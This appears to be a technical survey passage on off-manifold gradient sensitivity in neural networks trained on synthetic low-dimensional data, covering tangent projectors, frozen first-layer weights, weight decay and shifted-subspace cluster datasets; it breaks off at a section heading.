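# Synthetic datasets with known low-dimensional structure for studying off-manifold sensitivity

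## Tangent directions, normal directions and why known geometry helps

A neural network that classifies greyscale images takes in one number per pixel, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and pictures of handwritten digits occupy only a thin region of it. The manifold hypothesis is the common assumption that natural data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Under this assumption, training examples come only from on or near the surface, but the network computes an output for every point in the space.

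The network's behavior just off the surface has practical consequences. Adversarial perturbations, small input changes chosen to alter a network's decision, can move an input off the surface. Many methods for explaining a decision use the network's derivatives, which combine its response to realistic changes with its response to unrealistic ones. Nobody can separate these responses exactly for photographs, because nobody has a formula for the surface. Researchers therefore build synthetic datasets by choosing a surface and drawing every data point from it, which lets them calculate the two responses separately. The surface may be a flat subspace, a sphere, the output of a simple generator, or the set of images that a graphics program renders from a few settings.

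### A curve in a plane

If all the data lie on a smooth curve drawn on a sheet of paper, that curve is the data manifold. Each point has two coordinates, so the ambient dimension d is 2. There is only one way to move while staying on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension k is 1. At a data point, the tangent space is the line that just touches the curve, and the normal space is the line that crosses the curve at a right angle. A step of length h along the tangent line ends at a distance from the curve proportional to h², which is negligible when h is small, while a step of the same length along the normal line ends about h away.

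A k-dimensional data manifold in d-dimensional space has k tangent directions and d − k normal directions at each point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the codimension, d − k, is a main source of adversarial examples because a higher codimension gives more directions in which to leave the manifold. They considered a classifier robust if it is correct throughout a tube of some radius around the manifold. The tube is d-dimensional even if the manifold is a curve, so a finite sample from the curve gives little information about most of the tube.

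The input Jacobian describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its input. It is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. For a single output, such as the score of one class, the Jacobian is a single row, the input gradient g. A small input step u changes that output by about g·u.

Let P be the tangent projector, the matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector and removes the rest, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

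g = Pg + (I − P)g.

Pg and (I − P)g are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. A step along the manifold changes the output only through Pg, and a step in a normal direction only through (I − P)g. So the length of (I − P)g is the off-manifold sensitivity for small steps. For a network with many outputs, the same split applies to each row of the Jacobian.

The tangent share, ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖², is the fraction of g's squared length that lies along the manifold. It needs a baseline because even a random vector has some tangent part. In d dimensions, we can choose d perpendicular axes so that k of them span the tangent space. A random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length on each axis, so its tangent share averages k/d. With 784 pixels and an intrinsic dimension of 28, the baseline is 28/784, or 3.6%.

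Some papers use another scale. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) divides the lengths without squaring them, which gives a random baseline of about √(k/d). For one of its datasets, with k = 10 and d = 1024, that baseline is roughly 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the tangent share. The paper's fractions have to be squared before they can be compared with tangent shares.

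Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, related the tangent share to the effect of very weak Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. They proved that one minus the tangent share is the fraction of the mean squared output change that remains when only the normal part of the noise is applied.

The tangent share is a ratio, however, so it does not measure the gradient's absolute size. A network with a low tangent share can still be hard to disturb if its gradient is tiny. Normal directions are also usually so numerous that the gradient can be strongly concentrated in tangent directions even when the tangent share is modest. If half the squared gradient is tangent when k = 28 and d = 784, the average tangent direction carries 27 times as much of it as the average normal direction.

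### The tilted linear classifier

The smallest useful example has data on the horizontal axis of a plane. Every point has the form (x₁, 0), and its class is the sign of x₁. Consider the classifier

f(x) = x₁ + a·x₂,

which chooses the class by the sign of f. Since x₂ is zero on all the data, every value of a gives the same output, the same training loss and the same test accuracy. The gradient is (1, a), so the normal derivative is a and the tangent share is 1/(1 + a²). The decision boundary is the line x₁ + a·x₂ = 0, at a distance of |x₁| / √(1 + a²) from the data point.

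| a | Output at (1, 0) | Normal derivative | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Tangent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

As a increases, the boundary rotates about the origin until it lies almost along the data. The shortest path from a data point to the boundary is then nearly vertical and leads away from the data of both classes. An adversary restricted to the normal direction needs a step of |x₁| / |a|, which is only slightly longer than the shortest step when a is large.

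The idea comes from *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which tilts the boundary of a linear classifier, in any number of dimensions, along a chosen direction. If the data have no variance in that direction, tilting multiplies every classification score by the same positive number, so no data point changes class, however close the tilt comes to a right angle. If the data have a little variance in that direction, few points change class. In the paper's worked example, the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across it, and increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle reclassifies 0.2% of the data.

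Tanay and Griffin examined whether a real training procedure tilts the boundary. They trained linear support vector machines, which seek a separating boundary with a wide margin, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and measured the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The angle was about 5% of a right angle under the strongest regularization and 92% under the weakest. The tilted weights used directions of low variance but never those of zero variance, where a tilt cannot help to fit a training point.

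That effect disappeared when they rescaled all directions to equal variance before training. Numerical residue in directions that should have had no variance dominated the weights. A perturbation of order 10⁻¹⁸ could then change the predicted class of an image, although the classifier performed very well on ordinary test digits. So a penalty on the weights protects the flat directions only in coordinates where those directions have almost no variance.

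### What the data leave open

The freedom to choose a does not depend on the data being flat or the classifier being linear. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that, under mild technical conditions, any smooth function on a data manifold can be extended to a smooth function on the whole space, and its slopes in the normal directions at each point of the manifold can be chosen freely as long as they vary smoothly.

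The proof repeats the tilted classifier's construction on each patch of the manifold. Near any point on the manifold, one can choose coordinates in which the manifold is the set where the last d − k coordinates are zero. The proof multiplies each of those coordinates by the desired slope in its direction and adds the products to the original function. These added terms are zero on the manifold, as a·x₂ is on the horizontal axis, and have the prescribed derivatives. A standard gluing construction then joins the patches and preserves both properties.

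Unlike the normal part, the tangent part Pg is determined by the function's values on the manifold, because the derivative along a curve inside the manifold depends only on those values. Two functions that agree on the manifold therefore have the same Pg there. For this reason, Anders and colleagues proposed projecting gradient-based explanations onto the tangent space.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, with weight 0.9, and income, with weight 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so a gradient-based explanation now attributes the score mainly to income and tax instead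 of gender. Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers until their explanations took the shape of the number 42. Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of three standard datasets.

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar result to a language model's hidden activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. They trained a small add-on for a Llama model to manipulate a readout that other researchers compute from averaged Jacobians. On a test sentence, the word "banana" dropped to rank 83 in the readout and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to the top, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same. They also pointed out that such theorems establish only that a suitable smooth function exists. In a real network, limited capacity and regularization constrain the normal part, which was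 highly informative in their experiments.

The training loss on clean data therefore does not determine how a model behaves in normal directions, so other factors must. The tilted classifier is simple enough to show the effect of each factor.

Initialization matters because the derivative of the loss with respect to a contains the factor x₂, which is zero on the data, so plain gradient descent leaves a at its starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) bases its analysis of nonlinear networks on the same observation. Under explicit regularization with a penalty on squared weights, the best solution has a = 0, because any nonzero a increases the penalty without improving the fit to the data. Srinivas and colleagues note that, more generally, when data lie on a linear subspace, weight decay brings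 the weights of a linear model into the span of the data, and the model then ignores normal perturbations. Architecture can fix the slope regardless of the data. If a design forces both coordinates to share one weight, as convolutional networks do across positions in an image, the boundary has a = 1.

The choice of optimizer matters when the data line is not aligned with the coordinate axes. Suppose the data lie along the direction (1, 2). Plain gradient descent on a linear model moves the weights only along (1, 2). Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each coordinate by the size of its recent gradients, takes its first step along (1, 1), and a tenth of the squared length of that step is normal to the data. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows by an explicit construction that, in one regime of learning-rate schedules, large early gradients can have a lasting effect on the rescaling, so that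 the final direction of the weights depends on where they started as well as on the data.

A preference that arises without an explicit penalty is usually called implicit regularization. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it to the training algorithm, the initialization, the parameterization and the path training takes, and adds that whether the preference helps depends on the data and the architecture.

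Good generalization does not determine whether a classifier's gradient is tangent or normal to the data manifold. For every ambient dimension above 1, Bordt and colleagues constructed a manifold and a classifier with zero test error. The classifier's gradient is fully tangent at more than 49% of the data and fully normal at more than another 49%. The classifier also has the largest possible margin within its family of networks. Even an ideal classifier does not define the correct prediction off the manifold, because the best possible prediction at a point depends on how likely each class is to produce that point, and no class produces points there.

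### Empty and label-bearing normal directions

In the tilted example, any dependence on x₂ is a fault because x₂ is an empty normal direction, meaning that the data never vary along it and it has no bearing on the label. A step along x₂ takes the input further from every data point of both classes, as Melamed and colleagues stress, so nothing about the data could justify a change of decision.

If one class lies on the line x₂ = 0 and the other on the line x₂ = 1, the vertical direction is still normal to the data, but it is label-bearing because it separates the classes. The classifier f(x) = x₂ − 1/2 has a tangent share of zero. Its boundary is halfway between the lines, which makes it the most robust classifier possible, so penalizing its normal slope would make it worse.

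Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat such cases by giving each class its own manifold. They define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest data points lie on two or more class manifolds. For two concentric spheres, the decision axis is the sphere midway between them, and the classes differ only in the radial direction, which is normal to both spheres. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used concentric spheres in 500 dimensions in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The intrinsic dimension is 499, so a random direction has a tangent share of 99.8%, while a classifier that depends only on the radius has a tangent share of zero. A low tangent share is therefore a warning sign only where the normal directions carry no information about the class.

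Many datasets have both kinds of normal direction. If we lift the two parallel lines into three-dimensional space by setting x₃ = 0, x₂ still separates the classes, but x₃ carries no information about them. The classifier f(x) = x₂ − 1/2 + a·x₃ is perfect on the data for every a, and its boundary lies at a distance of 1 / (2√(1 + a²)) from each point. To judge such a network, we have to split the normal part of the gradient again, separating the component that helps distinguish the classes from the rest.

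On a curved manifold, a direction can be normal at one point and tangent at another. On a circle, for example, the horizontal direction is normal at the rightmost point and tangent at the top, so the data vary horizontally near the top but hardly at all near the rightmost point. A network trained on the whole circle therefore receives some information about every direction in the plane, which data on a straight line can't provide.

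Tangent directions need not be relevant to the label. Srinivas and colleagues separate the signal in an image, such as a cat or dog, from a distractor, such as a background that is independent of the class. Changing the background keeps the image realistic, and a good classifier's output should not change.

### Obtaining the projector

For a flat subspace, the projector is P = UUᵀ at every point, where the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For a sphere of radius r centered at the origin, the only normal direction at x is along x, so P = I − xxᵀ/r².

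A generator is a function G that turns k latent factors z into a data point x = G(z). Its derivative is a matrix D with d rows and k columns, and column i is the direction in which x moves when factor i changes. If the columns are independent, they span the tangent space, and the orthogonal projection onto that space is P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. The generator can be a neural network. Bordt and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. They then generated a new dataset with the decoder, the half that reconstructs. Its images look like digits, and their tangent spaces can be computed by differentiating the decoder.

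Many renderers don't provide derivatives. One can instead render two images, one with a single factor increased by a small amount h and one with it decreased by h, then subtract the second from the first and divide by 2h. Repeating this for each factor gives approximate columns of D. For a smooth renderer, the error shrinks in proportion to h² until h is so small that rounding errors in the pixel values outweigh the difference between the images. The method works only for factors that vary continuously, such as position or angle, because a discrete change, such as replacing a cube with a ball, has no tangent direction.

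Natural data comes with no known formula, so researchers estimate P from the examples, commonly by fitting a flat k-dimensional surface to a point's nearest neighbours. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) shows that a good estimate needs a neighbourhood of intermediate size, because noise hides the surface's direction in a small neighbourhood and curvature distorts the fit in a large one. Such a size may not exist. Anders and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of a photograph in CIFAR-10 were not slight variations of it, so they estimated its tangent space with an autoencoder instead.

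An error in the estimated tangent space mixes the tangent and normal parts of the gradient. Write Q for the estimated projector. The measured tangent part is Qg = QPg + Q(I − P)g, where the last term is normal slope counted as tangent. This term is zero for every g only if every estimated tangent direction is truly tangent. If the gradient is entirely normal and the estimated tangent space is tilted 10 degrees towards it, the measured tangent share is 3% instead of zero, almost as much as the random baseline of 3.6% in the earlier example. Such errors can affect tangent shares measured on natural images, but not those measured on the decoder-generated digits of Bordt and colleagues, because the decoder gives the tangent spaces exactly.

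Testing a tangent-space estimator requires a surface whose true tangent spaces are known. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) tests its method on a torus with added noise and scores it by the largest angle between the estimated and true tangent planes. Mackey and colleagues tested theirs on a small network trained to do modular addition and to reconstruct a short vector. They could work out the network's internal geometry separately. Fitting a flat surface to neighbouring activations gave noisy estimates, but carrying the input's tangent directions forward through the network's derivatives recovered the true tangent spaces almost perfectly.

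## Data on a single linear subspace: weights that training never changes

In the tilted linear classifier, plain gradient descent leaves the slope a at its starting value because the data never vary in that direction. Melamed and colleagues extended this observation to a nonlinear network and calculated how much off-manifold sensitivity the unchanged starting weights cause. Their data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace P of d-dimensional space. The other ℓ = d − k directions are empty normal directions, so any response to them is a fault.

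The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + u_mσ(w_m·x), where σ(t) = max(t, 0).

The function σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron i is active at x if w_i·x is positive, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each coordinate of each weight vector w_i starts as an independent Gaussian random number with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights u_i are +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed. Gradient descent, on all the data or on random batches, then adjusts the w_i to reduce the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1.

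### The frozen part of each weight vector

For one training example (x, y) at which neuron i is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is

−y · u_i · x / (1 + e^(yN(x))).

If the neuron is inactive, the derivative is zero. Otherwise it is a number times x, so a training step on this example adds a multiple of x to w_i. A step on a batch adds a sum of such multiples, which lies in P because all the training inputs do.

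We can write each weight vector as w_i = p_i + q_i, where p_i is in P and q_i is perpendicular to P. Training changes p_i but leaves q_i exactly at its initial value, regardless of how long training runs or how many examples there are. This also holds with momentum, which only combines earlier updates.

For any x in P, q_i·x is zero, so the frozen part q_i does not affect the output at x, which neurons are active there, or the later updates of p_i. After training, the q_i are still independent Gaussian vectors, unrelated to what the network has learned. This independence makes an exact calculation possible in a trained network.

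In earlier work, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) solved the training dynamics of a linear network and found that it learns each input direction at a speed proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. Where the variance is zero, the weights never change from their starting values. Advani and Saxe called these directions the frozen subspace. In their setting, the directions were frozen because there were fewer training examples than input coordinates. New inputs did vary in these directions, so large starting weights raised the test error. *Minnorm training* (2018) removed this dependence on the starting weights with an algorithm that seeks the smallest weights that fit the data.

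If the whole data distribution lies on P, test inputs don't vary in the frozen directions either, and test accuracy is unaffected.

### How large the normal gradient is

At a point x₀ in P, the normal part of the input gradient is the sum of u_i q_i over the active neurons. Each q_i has ℓ random coordinates with variance 1/d, and u_i² is 1/m. If s neurons are active, each coordinate of the sum has variance s/(md), so the sum has mean squared length sℓ/(md).

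The length of a random vector with many independent coordinates is nearly always close to its typical value. Melamed and colleagues proved that the normal gradient has length at least √(sℓ/(2md)) and at most √(2sℓ/(md)). Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights.

For a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, ℓ = 756. If half the neurons are active, the typical length of the normal gradient is 0.69, with a lower bound of 0.49 and an upper bound of 0.98. Each bound fails with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The width of the network cancels out, leaving only the fraction of active neurons. The ambient dimension matters little once most directions are normal. Doubling it to 1568 raises the typical length from 0.69 to 0.70.

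Whether 0.69 is large depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. If each coordinate is about 1 in size, an input has length 28. Suppose the output there is 5. If the slope stayed constant, a normal step of length 7, a quarter of the input's length, would bring the output to zero. Because this network has no bias terms, N(x₀) equals the inner product of the input gradient with x₀, so the tangent part of the gradient must have length at least 5/28, or 0.18. At that minimum, the tangent share is 6%, not far above the random baseline of 3.6%.

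Melamed and colleagues argued that outputs cannot become very large under the logistic loss. The slope of the loss falls exponentially as the output on a correctly classified example grows, and is below 0.00005 at an output of 10. If the number of training steps is at most polynomial in d, the smallest output on the training set grows no faster than about log²(d). The length of an input with coordinates of constant size grows much faster, like √d, so in high dimensions the step that cancels the output should be short compared with the input. They described this estimate as rough, partly because a steep slope at x₀ doesn't guarantee that the predicted class ever changes, since the slope can change along the way as neurons switch on and off.

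### One direction that works at every point

To prove that the class does change, Melamed and colleagues built a perturbation z from the frozen weights. They added the q_i of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracted the q_i of all neurons with positive output weights. Suppose that N(x₀) is positive.

A step along z changes the input of neuron i in proportion to q_i·z. This product contains the squared length ‖q_i‖², which is about ℓ/d, with a plus sign if u_i is negative and a minus sign if u_i is positive. It also contains the overlaps of q_i with the other m − 1 frozen vectors, which add up to roughly √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the squared-length term dominates. The step then raises the input of every neuron that lowers the output and reduces the input of every neuron that raises it, so a long enough step makes the output negative. If the output starts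 out negative, a long enough step along −z makes it positive.

The construction of z does not depend on x₀, so the same direction works for the whole subspace, and only the sign and length of the step vary from point to point. The normal gradient at x₀ would not work in this proof because it includes contributions only from neurons that are active at x₀. A step along it might activate other neurons that cancel the change.

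The theorem needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), and this condition is severe. With d = 784 and ℓ = 756, a hidden layer of 3 neurons requires 567 normal directions, which are available, but a layer of 4 requires 906. A layer of 100 neurons would need about 50,000. The guaranteed length is also generous: the perturbation is no longer than

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/r) · √(d/ℓ),

where r is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). For m = 3 and r = 1, this comes to 35 times the output. With an output of 1, the bound exceeds the length of the input in the earlier example. Melamed and colleagues attributed the condition on ℓ to their method of proof. The gradient bounds, which hold at any width, are the more informative result for networks of ordinary size, and the evidence that normal perturbations change the class in such networks comes from experiments.

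### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Since the normal gradient consists entirely of starting values, shrinking them reduces it directly. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the upper bound becomes β√(2sℓ/m). The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Melamed and colleagues considered β = 1/(d√2), which is smaller by a factor of √(2d), or about 40 when d = 784. The normal gradient then has length at most 1/√d, or 0.036, regardless of how many neurons are active. By the constant-slope estimate, canceling an output of 1 at an input of length 28 would take a normal step of at least 28.

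The other remedy is L2 regularization, which adds the penalty (λ/2)·Σ‖w_i‖² to the loss. In the normal directions the penalty is the only source of change. With step size η, every training step multiplies q_i by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps

q_i(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · q_i(0).

The penalty also shrinks p_i, but there the gradient of the original loss counteracts it. The normal gradient ends up the same as if training had started with smaller normal weights and used no penalty.

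The shrinkage can be slow, so a network trained briefly with a light penalty keeps most of its random initial response in directions normal to the subspace. With ηλ = 0.0001, the factor is 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. It takes about 37,000 steps to fall below 1/√(2d), the 40-fold reduction above.

In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) proved that the first-layer weights normal to the data subspace stay fixed when a deep ReLU network is trained without regularization, and decay to zero under a suitable L2 penalty. They tested the penalty on a regression problem with three data coordinates and two empty ones. A stronger penalty reduced the network's response to the empty coordinates but also raised the training and test losses.

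### Experiments on flat data

In experiments reported in 2023, Melamed and colleagues relaxed several assumptions of their theorems. Their small networks had bias terms, and training adjusted every layer. For each dataset, they compared ordinary training with training from a smaller initialization and training with an L2 penalty.

| Data | Network | Smaller initialization | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
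| 7 points on the line y = x in a plane | 2 layers, width 100 | all weights divided by 3 | 0.005 |
| The same 7 points | 5 layers, width 100 | all weights divided by 3 | 0.01 |
| 25 points on a grid in the plane z = 0 | 2 layers, width 400 | all weights divided by 3 | 0.005 |
| 25 points on a grid in the plane z = 0.5 | 2 layers, width 4,000 | first-layer weights divided by about 3.5 | 0.8, first layer only |

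After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the data points in the direction normal to the data subspace. Both remedies moved it farther from the points. For the grid in the plane z = 0 and for the line with the five-layer network, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the subspace, like that of the tilted classifier with a = 0.

Melamed and colleagues stopped training early, when the smallest value of yN(x) on the training set reached 0.3, or 0.1 for the grid in the plane z = 0. At 0.3 the logistic loss is 0.55, compared with 0.69 for an output of zero. The learned parts of the weights had therefore grown little, which makes the frozen parts look relatively important.

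In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space. They repeated the training with the first layer's starting weights divided by various factors. They then picked 200 points at random and searched for the perturbation needed to change the predicted class, either within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, or without restriction. Smaller starting weights made the network harder to attack in the perpendicular and unrestricted searches, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. The same pattern appeared for handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions.

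This matches the mechanism closely, since changing the first layer's starting values should affect only the directions in which training leaves those values unchanged. The unrestricted result also shows that these frozen directions contributed to the network's overall weakness, because the search could have used tangent directions instead.

Training never changes the components of the weights that are perpendicular to the span of all the training inputs. The sphere's radial direction is normal to the sphere at each point but lies inside the subspace that the sphere spans, so training does change the weights in that direction. If a curved manifold spans the whole space, no weight components stay fixed, even if the manifold's codimension is high at every point. Melamed and colleagues left open the question of when small normal perturbations exist for such manifolds.

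### Deeper networks

A deeper network also has a frozen part as long as its first layer is fully connected, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight vector is still a scalar multiple of x, whatever the later layers do. The frozen q_i do not affect training or the network's outputs on the data, so they remain random and independent of everything the network learns.

In a deeper network, the size of the normal gradient cannot be calculated before training. At a point x₀ in P, let v_i be the derivative of the output with respect to the input of first-layer neuron i. The normal gradient is the sum of v_i q_i over all i, and its typical length is β·√ℓ·‖v‖. In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, ‖v‖ is √(s/m), which gives the earlier formula, but in a deeper network ‖v‖ depends on training.

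He and colleagues bounded how much a normal step can change the output of a ReLU network of any depth. Their bound grows with the product of the later layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A narrow later layer may not filter out the disturbance, because clean data don't train the network to do so. In experiments with 5,000 training points, the mean squared output change grew in proportion to the square of the starting normal weights, as their analysis predicts.

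In a deep linear network, training can amplify the effect of weights that it never changes. The network's L layers multiply into a single weight vector. He et al. studied the case in which consecutive layers start with matching scales. If the tangent weight starts above its target, training shrinks the layers and, with them, the overall normal weight. If the tangent weight starts between zero and its target, the overall normal weight grows.

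With one data direction and a comparatively small normal weight, their equations imply that when the tangent weight of an L-layer network grows by a factor of c, the normal weight grows by a factor of c^((L−1)/L). A 100-fold increase in the tangent weight comes with a 10-fold increase in the normal weight in a two-layer network and a 40-fold increase in a five-layer one. A network that starts with small weights has to grow them more to fit the data, so depth can undo part of the benefit of starting small.

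The theorem about a universal direction is harder to extend. Its proof relies on a single hidden layer and on output weights of equal and constant size, which together fix the effect of every neuron on the output. Melamed and colleagues left deeper networks and convolutional networks to future work.

### Adam, convolutions and planes that miss the origin

The proofs simplify the geometry by rotating the data so that P is spanned by the first k coordinate axes. This is valid for gradient descent, which gives the same result, up to the rotation, on rotated data, but not for Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately.

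If P is aligned with the coordinate axes, the gradient in the normal coordinates is exactly zero, and Adam does not change the weights there. In any other orientation, Adam's rescaled update generally points out of P, as in the earlier example of data along the direction (1, 2). The normal weights then change during training and may not stay random or keep their original size. The gradient bounds no longer apply, and whether the network becomes more or less sensitive depends on the details of the run.

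A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The gradient for a filter is a weighted sum of image patches, so the filter stays frozen only in directions perpendicular to every patch. A 3 by 3 filter on greyscale images has nine weights. Even images from a low-dimensional subspace generally contain enough different patches to span all nine dimensions, so no direction stays frozen. The network can still respond to directions normal to the data subspace, but it does so through filters that training has adjusted for other purposes.

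If the plane does not pass through the origin, the argument changes for only one normal direction, the perpendicular from the origin to the plane. Every input has the same component c in this direction, where c is the plane's distance from the origin, so each training step changes the weight in this direction by c times the change in the neuron's bias. This weight acts as a second bias, and a penalty on the weights no longer drives it to zero if fitting the data requires the offset. Training still leaves the weights in the other ℓ − 1 normal directions unchanged. Subtracting the average of the data from every input makes the plane pass through the origin and restores the original argument.

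The grid in the plane z = 0.5 is an example. It is offset from the origin along its only normal direction, so no normal weight in that network was strictly frozen. The two remedies had a visibly weaker effect on this grid than on the one in the plane z = 0. Melamed and colleagues chose the initialization to make the effect smaller and easier to draw, but the offset may also have contributed.

### Data that are almost flat

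Real measurements rarely lie exactly on a subspace. He and colleagues added independent noise of standard deviation σ in the normal directions and used labels that depend only on the tangent coordinates. In linear networks, the normal weight then moves towards a definite value, in time proportional to 1/σ². With σ = 0.05, this takes about 400 times as long as in a direction of unit variance. If training stops earlier, the network behaves almost as if the data lay exactly on the subspace.

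Training moves the normal weight towards a nonzero value, because the noise in the N training examples has small chance correlations with the labels and the network fits them. This value is at most of order 1/(σ√N). If the noise is weak and the examples are few, it can be larger than the starting weight, and stopping early is then better.

In the same study, the mean squared response to a normal step fell more slowly for ReLU networks, roughly as N^(−0.4) compared with 1/N for linear networks. Halving it therefore takes nearly six times as many examples with a ReLU network, rather than twice as many.

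### Choosing among perfect solutions

Whether weights stay frozen depends on the training algorithm. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network without assuming how training reaches it. If the layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the data determine the product W₂W₁ on all directions in which inputs occur, but the product can take any value on unobserved directions. Two networks that fit the data optimally can therefore differ as functions only in how they respond to unobserved directions.

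Noise in the inputs removes the ambiguity in how the network responds to unobserved directions. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, it increases the expected loss of an optimal solution by (σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖², where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solutions with the smallest increase do not respond to unobserved directions.

Such a solution can still have nonzero first-layer weights in the unobserved directions, as long as the second layer cancels them. Training on clean data with gradient descent provides no error signal that would lead to this cancellation. In the solution with the smallest total squared weights, the first-layer weights in these directions are zero, which is consistent with the effect of weight decay.

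Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They added weights in input directions that the data did not contain, which left the predictions on clean images unchanged. Adding noise to the images raised the test error of the modified networks faster than that of the originals, but adding noise to the networks' parameters did not. Other changes that preserved the networks' outputs, such as duplicating hidden neurons, did not make them more sensitive to noisy images. Weights in unobserved directions can therefore make a trained nonlinear network more sensitive to input noise too, although in this experiment the researchers added those weights themselves.

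### Whether longer training removes the effect

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that the frozen weights stop mattering if training converges. Their argument uses a theorem by Lyu and Li about networks trained with the logistic loss. Under some technical conditions, once the average loss on n examples falls below 1/n, the weights grow without limit and their overall direction approaches that of a solution to the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give yN(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

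In any such solution, each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no normal part. The frozen q_i do not shrink, but the p_i grow until the q_i are negligible by comparison. Haldar and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability found by Melamed and colleagues results from finite training and large starting weights. They accepted that it remains relevant in practice, where training is always finite.

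The argument depends on the loss. With the squared loss that He and colleagues used, the outputs stop growing when they match their targets. Nothing then drives the learned weights to grow without limit, and the frozen part keeps its size relative to them.

With the logistic loss, the limit exists, but training approaches it extremely slowly. In the two-layer network with fixed output weights and a single training example, the output N grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^N), or roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps add only 2.3 to the output. The normal gradient stays at its typical value of 0.69, so the estimated normal distance to the decision boundary grows in proportion to the output.

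| Output N | Estimated normal distance to the boundary | Training steps, relative to N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 150 |
| 20 | 29 | 3 million |
| 200 | 288 | 10⁸⁵ |

For easily separated data, ordinary training can achieve the first doubling, so longer training helps somewhat. But the 40-fold improvement in the last row is out of reach without weight decay. Weight decay with ηλ = 0.0001 achieves it in about 37,000 steps. These figures assume a constant step size.

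If training also adjusts the output weights, the improvement is even slower, because growing output weights amplify the effect of the frozen parts. By the rule for deep linear networks, the normal distance then grows only as the L-th root of the output, where L is the number of layers. In a two-layer network, the output has to quadruple for the distance to double.

The objection is therefore correct about the limit, but it matters little for networks trained in practice on flat data without weight decay. Haldar and colleagues' explanation of off-manifold attacks does not require frozen weights, because their clusters lie on copies of a subspace shifted by different amounts, so the network can learn from differences in the normal directions.

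## Clusters on shifted copies of a subspace: normal weights that training does learn

Haldar and colleagues gave each cluster of data its own shifted copy of the subspace. The network then learns a gradient normal to the subspace from the offsets between the copies, rather than having only the one left from its initial weights.

### Parallel planes

The dataset has R clusters, and all points of a cluster belong to the same one of two classes. A point begins as a signal s = μ_r + ξ in k dimensions, where μ_r is the center of cluster r and ξ is a small deviation. The network receives the d-dimensional point

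x = Ms + ζ_r + ω.

The matrix M has k perpendicular unit columns, so it maps the signal into d dimensions without changing lengths or angles. All points of cluster r share the offset ζ_r, whose d coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance τ². The noise ω differs from point to point and has length at most 1.

Without the noise, every cluster lies on a k-dimensional plane, and the planes are parallel, so the tangent projector is P = MMᵀ everywhere. The tangent part of an offset ζ_r moves the cluster within its plane, and the normal part, n_r = (I − P)ζ_r, shifts the plane away from the others. Haldar and colleagues call the number of normal directions, ℓ = d − k, the dimension gap. The squared length of n_r averages ℓτ².

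### Offsets inside the weights

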